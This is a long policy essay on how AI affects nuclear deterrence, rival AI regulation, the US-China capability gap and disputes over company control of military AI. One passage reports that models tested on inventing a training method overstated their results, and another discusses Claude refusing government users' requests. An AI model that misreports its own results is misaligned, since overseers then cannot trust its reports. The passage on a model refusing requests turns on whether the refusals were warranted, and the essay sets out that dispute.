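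They tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. Some versions of the warning were ambiguous, while others explicitly threatened nuclear use, through either ordinary procedures or an automated system. Participants judged how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and whether their own country should give in.

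Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones, whether or not they involved automation. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that made one might face a better-armed opponent later.

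Survey answers are a weak guide to how a cabinet would act in a real crisis. The participants were also simply told that Russia had automated the system, whereas a real opponent would have to be convinced. Moscow could claim to have given up control but secretly keep an off switch, and outsiders could not easily check the software. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems but warn that governments might want them anyway. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi proposes keeping an air gap between early-warning systems and launch commands, so that there is no electronic connection through which an alarm could trigger a launch. This would rule out fully automatic retaliation, but an officer could still believe a false alarm.

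### When trust runs ahead of performance

Horowitz thinks the danger of an AI system depends on the gap between how well it works and how well its users think it works. When a technology is new, enthusiastic users can overestimate it, which leads to automation bias. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little even as it improves, and armed forces may neglect tools that would help them. With enough experience, users' trust comes to match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

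Automation bias has already killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after operators relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable information contradicted it.

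Too little trust in AI can also cause harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept their soldiers using familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loading ones already worked well. In a nuclear crisis, officers who distrusted a good AI system might ignore evidence that an alarm was false. Still, Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning because it would protect against automation bias.

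The American military may trust some AI too little and some too much. Tucker (2026, *Will airmen trust AI?*) reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Four days before that article appeared, critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

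Calibration depends on experience, so it will be especially difficult for nuclear warning. In the earlier example, the better system raised a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher, a country would have to run the system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Engineers can save time by replaying old sensor data, but those recordings may not include the unusual conditions that cause the next error.

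Horowitz also argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to automate dangerously, because they can wait while people check an alarm. He therefore expects weaker nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Autocrats may also be motivated to automate if they do not trust their officers to obey a launch order.

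The United States fits this prediction so far. Its 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter also fits if Soviet leaders built it because they feared an attack would kill them before they could respond. Russia today is a harder case, because it has a large and varied arsenal but is developing Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo, to operate without a crew. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its sense that its conventional forces are inferior to America's. That may be right, but if conventional weakness can also lead a state to automate, confidence in the second strike explains less than it first appears.

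### Conventional weapons near nuclear forces

According to Chernavskikh and Palayer's SIPRI paper, AI in conventional forces can affect a nuclear crisis even if governments keep AI away from nuclear weapons. This is because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which experts call entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Confidence in a second strike would not remove this danger.

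Suppose the United States uses AI to plan a cyberattack on a Russian satellite that guides conventional strikes but also supports nuclear forces. The Americans might see the attack as limited, while Russian commanders might see it as the start of an attempt to disable their nuclear deterrent. AI could worsen this existing problem by making such an attack look easier and giving commanders less time to ask what else the satellite does.

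Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike a Russian early-warning radar and bases for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not done so, which suggests that its leaders can distinguish some conventional attacks on nuclear equipment from the start of a nuclear war. That might be harder in a war with the United States, which could follow up with far more weapons.

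The time leaders have also depends on how each country organises its forces. Russia and the United States can launch some weapons within minutes of a warning. China and India store most of their warheads apart from their missiles, which delays any launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision. The same faulty AI assessment might therefore do more harm in Washington or Moscow than in Beijing, though China would lose some of this protection if it kept more warheads ready to fire.

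Horowitz accepts that conventional AI could threaten stability even if governments handled nuclear AI safely, so the disagreement with Chernavskikh and Palayer is mostly about which risk deserves more attention. Recent American practice supports both positions. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon, as Horowitz would expect of a country with a secure second strike. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and had used it to support analysis and planning in Iran. For the United States, at least, AI is more likely to affect the next crisis through conventional operations than through the nuclear warning system.

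### How to find out

Armed forces could test the effect on warning crews by randomly assigning them to work with or without an AI system, giving them long stretches of routine data, and inserting a few false alarms and simulated attacks without notice. The alarms would have to be rare, since crews who expected one every hour would stay unusually alert. If crews with AI rejected more false alarms, missed no more attacks and left their leaders more time, AI would make this part of a crisis easier to control. If crews with AI rejected fewer false alarms because they trusted the system, the critics would be right, however accurate the software was on its own.

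To test how AI advice affects decisions, researchers could repeat Payne's games with teams of experienced officials, giving some teams an AI adviser, some a human adviser and some none. They would need to run many more than 21 games, under rules that sometimes reward concessions. Running the same crisis with systems trained on Russian and on Western doctrine would test Zatsepina's argument, especially if Russian and Western experts judged which signals each system had misread.

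Horowitz claims that states are more likely to automate when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. Testing this would take evidence from several countries over many years. The claim would be more plausible if Pakistan or North Korea automated warning or launch decisions while states with more secure arsenals did not, and less plausible if the secure states automated just as much. Much of this automation would be secret, so outsiders might learn of it only after an accident.

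Evidence about AI in conventional military operations should arrive sooner, because armed forces already use it in war. Their records could show how long officers spent checking each AI recommendation, how many they rejected, and how many of those they accepted were wrong. If checking times and rejections fell while the share of wrong recommendations stayed the same, that would suggest automation bias. Investigators could look for the same pattern in strikes near an opponent's radars, satellites and missile bases, where a mistake would be most likely to cause nuclear escalation.

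## Whether different rules give one power a lasting lead

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States usually argue that strict rules would let China take the lead. In May 2026, Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). If strict rules do make a country fall behind, each government has a reason to loosen its own. A country that keeps strict rules may also build more weapons to make up for the AI it expects to lack, which would weaken arms-race stability whether or not its fear was justified.

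### The rules in late 2026

| | Main rules | Do they bind companies? | Do they bind the armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Orders of December 2025, against state AI laws, and June 2026, on early government access to new models | Voluntary on paper | No |
| China | Registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content, rules for companion chatbots and AI agents | Yes, if they serve the public | No, since they cover public services |
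| European Union | AI Act | Yes, in stages until August 2028 | No, if the use is exclusively military |
| Russia | National strategy, voluntary ethics code, legal exemptions for experiments | Few binding duties | No |

The American executive order of December 2025 targets state governments. According to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, it orders a review of state AI laws and restricts federal money, such as broadband grants, for states that do not comply with a national framework. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the order as a way to protect American dominance in AI.

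The June order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. An early draft would have given the government 90 days with such models before release, but the signed version asks for 30, after the industry complained of overregulation (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). Ferren's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* attributes the retreat to worries about competing with China. Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

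Within two weeks the government went well beyond that. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its sister model Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events. Although the think tank is a critic of Trump, the technology journalist Timothy Lee used nearly the same phrase in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

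Companies cannot easily plan for this system because they cannot read its rules. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill, which has not become law, that would let Washington block unsafe models openly and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

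Neither executive order limits what the armed forces may do with AI. The June order requires the Pentagon to defend its networks, and a separate memorandum from the same month covers national security uses. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask what limits govern military AI.

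The June order may even help the armed forces. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Jen Roberts, one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), expects the order to give the United States an offensive cyber advantage. The order lets companies set conditions on how the government uses their models, but Beijing cannot see those conditions, so it could reasonably treat an American safety test as preparation for cyberattacks.

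China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since 2021. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to register generative models and test them before offering them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on political and social topics, and officials must find at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) also lists labelling requirements for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and emerging safeguards for AI agents. The 2023 regulation exempts organisations that build or use models without offering them to the public, so it does not cover the People's Liberation Army's use of its own systems.

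The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it burdens OpenAI as well as France's Mistral in that market. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so one sold to both armies and hospitals still has to comply when hospitals use it.

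The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2026 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Bans on AI that produces non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December. In July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and its rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, because the technical standards were not ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

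Russia has relied mainly on a national strategy, a voluntary ethics code from 2021 and legal exemptions for experiments to govern AI. Its armed forces follow the defence ministry's own policies, and the government has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

All four powers let their armed forces write their own rules. Most of the civilian rules take effect only when a company releases a model. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and China's 2023 regulation exempts purely internal models. A government would therefore learn very little from its rivals' AI laws about the military and unreleased systems it has most reason to fear.

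### What happened when China regulated

China is the best available test of whether rules slow a country down, because it has had the heaviest AI rules for about four years. The rules caused delays at first. Some companies waited several months for approval in 2023, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese models were already far behind American ones and looked likely to fall further behind, but DeepSeek and its competitors had largely caught up by early 2025. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes to their much greater capital and computing power.

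Beijing was adding rules throughout this period, while the gap first narrowed and then widened, so the rules can't explain both changes. China might have moved faster without them, but other forces outweighed any such effect. Sheehan also credits Beijing's practice of writing narrow rules, revising them often, and having companies help write technical standards. After years of meetings with developers, officials understood the technology better and became more reasonable about enforcement.

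The evidence from Russia and Europe is weaker but consistent with the same conclusion. Russia has the fewest binding rules of the four, but it has no company near the frontier because it lacks chips and many of its programmers have emigrated. Europe was already well behind when the AI Act entered into force in 2024.

A short delay before release, such as the 12 days GPT-5.6 waited, also reduces a country's lead less than it seems to. If a country is seven months ahead and holds back every model for one month of testing, its public lead falls to six months and stays there, however many models it tests, because its researchers keep working during the test. If each test instead stopped research for a month, and the country released four models a year, it would lose four months of its lead every year and have none left after 21 months. Governments worried about their position should therefore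 care much more about rules that interrupt research than about rules that postpone a launch.

Governments act on what they think a rival's rules are, so these beliefs affect arms-race stability. American opponents of regulation often assume that Beijing lets its companies do as they like, and Sheehan warns that leaders on both sides will assume the worst if they know nothing about the other's safeguards. The two governments would give up very little by explaining their domestic rules to each other, but doing so would not address their secret military programmes.

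### Money, chips and public opinion

Rules could also slow a country by driving away investors. The clearest Chinese example is the companies that left generative AI in 2023. But the difference in spending between the two countries is far too large for rules to explain. Chan (2026) told Congress in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average, although it compares four companies with one.

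Chinese industrial policy also lowers the value of the companies it supports. Local governments subsidise many competitors in the same sector, so profits fall, and investors cannot tell how long the support will last. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the example of electric vehicles, where total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth less than Tesla. If state direction sets China back at the frontier of AI, low company values are probably a bigger reason than chatbot rules.

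The other main constraint on China's AI companies is a shortage of advanced chips, mostly because of American export controls and a lack of capital. Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had about 41 per cent in 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, though each is considerably weaker than Nvidia's best. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase advanced production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a year, within a year or two. If China gets many more chips and then closes the gap while keeping its regulations, that would be evidence that the chip shortage, rather than the rules, had held it back.

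Too little regulation might also slow a country, if public distrust leads communities to refuse data centres and leaves developers short of computing power. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both American parties campaigned in 2026 on AI's threat to jobs, children's safety, and rising electricity bills that voters blame on data centres. Electricity is already a bottleneck for American developers, while China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the American delay comes from local opposition and how much from slow permits and missing equipment.

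The evidence that light rules speed up adoption is weak. In a 2024 survey cited by CSIS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. A 2025 McKinsey survey found the two regions almost level, at 56 and 57 per cent. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese people. These figures cover different groups and measure different things, so supporters of either system can cite one that favours it.

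### How large the gap is

The research group Epoch AI made the most precise public estimate of the lag in January 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each score an American model had already reached. Since 2023 the lag had averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April Chan used a range of industry benchmarks to put it at "several months or more". Sheehan thought in June that American companies had been regaining ground, so the gap in December may be toward the high end of these estimates.

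Benchmarks can also mislead. They cover models the public can use, and either country may have better ones in private. Chinese companies have improved some models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers. This can raise test scores more than general ability. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations.

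*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), the best public count of computing power, listed about 500 large AI computers. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. The list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reason to hide machines. American spending since then suggests that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not fallen much.

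The computing power used to train leading models has been growing about four- to fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the fivefold American advantage equals roughly a year of growth. Chinese models trail by seven months, so China seems to have recovered part of that year with more efficient methods. This is fairly good for arms-race stability, because a rival that has stayed seven months behind for three years, despite its chip shortage, has less reason to think it will soon be helpless. The lag would be less reassuring if progress sped up, because seven months would then mean a much larger difference in ability.

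### Frontier models and factories

China and the United States may be competing for different things. According to Chan, the goal of Chinese policymakers is to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services with AI, rather than to reach AGI, and this is the purpose of the "AI Plus" policy. CSIS describes the American economy as a bet on frontier AI that carries a structural risk if the expected productivity gains arrive late.

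*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar account from a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo. He said that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies compete to sell useful products, and that the idea of AGI interests some people in China but does not drive Communist Party policy. One expert's remarks at a private meeting are limited evidence, and he had an obvious interest in making China sound unthreatening. But the policy documents and spending that Chan and CSIS describe are consistent with his account. CSIS counts 2,027,200 factory robots in China in 2024, about five times the 393,700 in the United States.

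DeepSeek and Alibaba nevertheless say they want to build AGI. The Chinese government could quickly adopt their goal if it came to share the American view of what AGI would do, and it already has the engineers. Industrial strength also has military uses, since a country with many automated factories can mass-produce drones and missiles. American planners might therefore fear China's factories while Chinese planners fear American models. In arms races, each side commonly tries to match the other's strength and gives itself little credit for its own.

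### Whether a lead grows by itself

A lead in AI would be much more dangerous if the leading country could use its AI to speed up its own AI research and pull further ahead each month. This would produce the sudden shift in power that, in theory, can lead to preventive war. Four pieces of evidence from the autumn of 2026 bear on whether this feedback has begun.

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

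Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect is very recent, or if AI has taken over some of people's work without speeding up the whole process. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements, whereas an executive has reasons to impress investors. But a foreign intelligence service would also read the interview and might believe it.

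TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

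Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results show little about their ability to invent one.

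The tests are compatible, since a researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment without having new ideas. They may also explain why DeepMind saw no overall speed-up. If experiments took half of all research time and AI made that half 2.3 times as fast, research overall would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant experiments would only double its speed, because the remaining human work would take just as long. So far the evidence suggests that AI research helps a leader keep its lead but does not yet make that lead grow ever faster.

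TasteVal's trend is still a reason for concern. If efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, AI that is seven months ahead will be about five times as efficient. A leader that also had five times as many chips would have a very large advantage in research, at least until it ran out of useful experiments. But the trend covers less than a year, and TasteVal's tasks may soon become too easy to measure further improvement.

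A follower can also learn from the leader's work by distilling released models, reading published papers and hiring people who know the methods. The leader could stop much of this by keeping its best models private, but that would make theft more attractive, and the follower would have to guess how far behind it was.

### From the laboratory to the armed forces

Like Richard Danzig, Perry World House thinks AI's military effect depends on how well armed forces absorb it, because advantage comes more often from fitting a new technology into training, doctrine and routine than from inventing it. It expects absorption to be slow enough that agreements reached now would still apply for years as capabilities develop.

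The United States reportedly used a 20-month-old model to plan operations against Iran, which gives an idea of how long military adoption takes. If China is seven months behind and its armed forces adopted a domestic model a year after its release, they would be using AI equal to the American frontier of 19 months earlier. Slow adoption would then have erased the American lead in the AI that each military uses. It is unknown whether the Chinese military can adopt models that quickly, and it has fought no recent war that would show this.

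Slow adoption supports arms-race stability because it gives the lagging side time to respond before a new model has any effect. Cyber operations are the main exception. A model that finds software flaws needs no new ships or training exercises, and the June order could give the NSA one before most of the public has heard of it. Analysis of satellite images, which could expose mobile missiles, may also need little new equipment. These are the areas where even a lead of a few months might alarm a nuclear rival, and none of the four powers' civilian AI rules cover them.

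### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

The lag in months is a poor warning sign by itself, because it could stay at seven months while the gap in ability grew. Epoch AI or a government institute could publish how far the leader's index score rises during each seven-month period. If that rise kept growing while the lag stayed the same or increased, the follower would be falling further behind in ability. A lag that shrank as quickly as progress accelerated would suggest that the gap was not growing.

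A change in DeepMind's two measures would be more direct evidence. Its capability index would have to start rising faster without a matching increase in computing power, and the share of code changes that need people would have to fall sharply from 88 per cent. Epoch AI could also repeat its test every few months, using human methods published after each model's training ended. A model that regularly matched those methods could supply the new ideas that people still have to provide.

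The effect of secrecy can also be measured. If American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models still kept pace for another year, China would have shown that it can advance without copying. If Chinese progress instead slowed soon afterwards, the leader could make its advantage last by withholding its models, and Beijing would have more reason for alarm. The companies are already sharing information to prevent distillation, so this evidence may come fairly soon.

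The most useful number for assessing the nuclear balance would be the time between a model's release and its regular use by each country's armed forces. If that time stayed long, a lead could become permanent in the laboratories and remain harmless for years. If the United States cut it from 20 months to two while China took a year, the effective American lead would grow from nothing to 17 months without any change in the models. Neither government publishes this figure, but outsiders can roughly estimate it from contracts, budget documents and reports from current wars, more easily for the United States than for China.

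## Whether it matters that companies build the technology

Private companies have always helped to build American nuclear weapons. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium in the Second World War, and Lockheed Martin makes today's submarine missiles. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the nuclear material and control of the knowledge. Contractors therefore could not choose what weapons research to pursue or who could buy the results, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own research and customers.

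Private development of AI could affect deterrence in four ways. A government may not know what its firms possess, may be unable to promise restraint on their behalf, may be blamed for what their products or customers do, and may depend on a supplier that can refuse.

### Knowledge, promises, blame and refusal

A government cannot reassure a rival about a capability it does not know exists. Before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. government had that time to prepare only because Anthropic chose to brief it.

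A government's promise is harder to keep when several companies have to honour it. Suppose the United States promised China that no American laboratory would let AI do AI research without people, and five companies could break that promise. If each had a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five complied would be about 77 per cent. The US government can block the export of a model, as it did with Mythos in June, but it has no settled legal power to stop research inside a company.

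A country attacked with a private company's AI could wrongly blame that company's government. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. If the target had been a Russian command network, Moscow might have traced the attack to an American company and blamed Washington. In a similar case, an American denial might not persuade Beijing, because Chinese military analysts already treated AlphaGo as an extension of American power.

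A company's refusal matters most once the armed forces have built its product into their operations. The main test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

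On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

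Hegseth formally applied the "supply-chain risk" label to Anthropic on 3 March, under two laws. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

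### Two rulings that both stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. It filed in both because each law has its own route for appeals, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Rita Lin, a federal trial judge | Three appeals judges, by two votes to one |
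| Law behind the label | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other orders reviewed | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban for all contractors | None |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Outcome | Label and both bans unlawful | Label lawful |

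The September decision did not overturn the August one, because the Washington court does not hear appeals from California. Those go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government had already appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington judges. Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but not out of contractors' other business. Other agencies can still buy it.

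The judges also disagreed about Hegseth's motive, and this disagreement is harder to explain by the difference between the laws. Lin relied on Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance", the thin written justification and Michael's friendly email. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington majority found Hegseth had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

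The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide how AI is used, because voters can remove a president who misuses it but not the head of a company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Claude is also built into other contractors' products, so the Pentagon argued that declining to buy it directly would not remove the risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

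Anthropic answers that it never tried to veto particular operations and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Lin agreed, and added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier without calling Anthropic a saboteur. In its request for a new hearing, Anthropic said that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

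Part of the factual dispute is over what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The Pentagon first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not, because once the model is running on military systems, Anthropic can neither reach it nor see what users ask it. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might poison a later version. The appeals court pointed instead to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, in which a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem.

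A model can refuse a request at a bad moment even if its maker cannot switch it off. Commanders can reasonably worry about this, but the military can look for such refusals before it relies on a model, and it does test each new version of Claude. The same concern applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

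The dispute was still open in November. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist in early September, after Lin's ruling, but that the administration was divided. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

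### Eight suppliers and a rule against interference

Washington responded to the dispute by reducing its dependence on any one company. In May 2026, while excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. A presidential memorandum in June directed agencies to adopt models from several suppliers quickly, and to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that the Biden policy the memorandum replaces had created dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

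With eight suppliers, a single refusal matters much less. If each had an even chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, the chance that all eight refused would be about 0.4 per cent. But companies may not decide independently, because an objection shared among engineers could affect several suppliers at once. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google later let the contract lapse.

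Changing suppliers also takes time. If the company that refuses is three months ahead of the next American one, the armed forces lose three months of progress. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so the work of replacing a model may matter more than the difference in quality. A supplier that refused during a crisis could do harm even if seven others were willing to help.

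The June rule protects systems already in use. It does not oblige a company to sell its next model, and it cannot by itself remove a refusal that the company trained into a model before delivery. It can also delay the repair of a dangerous fault in a military system, because the company that discovers the fault must wait for approval unless the government has agreed in advance to emergency repairs.

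The eight agreements give China and Russia reason not to count on American companies to restrain the American military. A contract that forbade lethal autonomous warfare would have supported the promise of human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. The Pentagon maintains that the government should set that limit, and the June memorandum orders a new version of its directive on autonomous weapons. Beijing knows that the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on the limit, but it won't know what the Pentagon will require of itself until it can read the new directive.

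### Starlink in Ukraine

The June rule would have mattered more for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. As the invasion began in February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disrupted another satellite network that Ukraine used. SpaceX activated Starlink in Ukraine within days, and Ukrainian units soon relied on it to communicate and to direct drones and artillery. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX can see where its terminals are and switch them off.

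In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and asked SpaceX to provide Starlink coverage there. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Isaacson at first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this to say that the coverage had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of working coverage in September 2022, which cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive in the south. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

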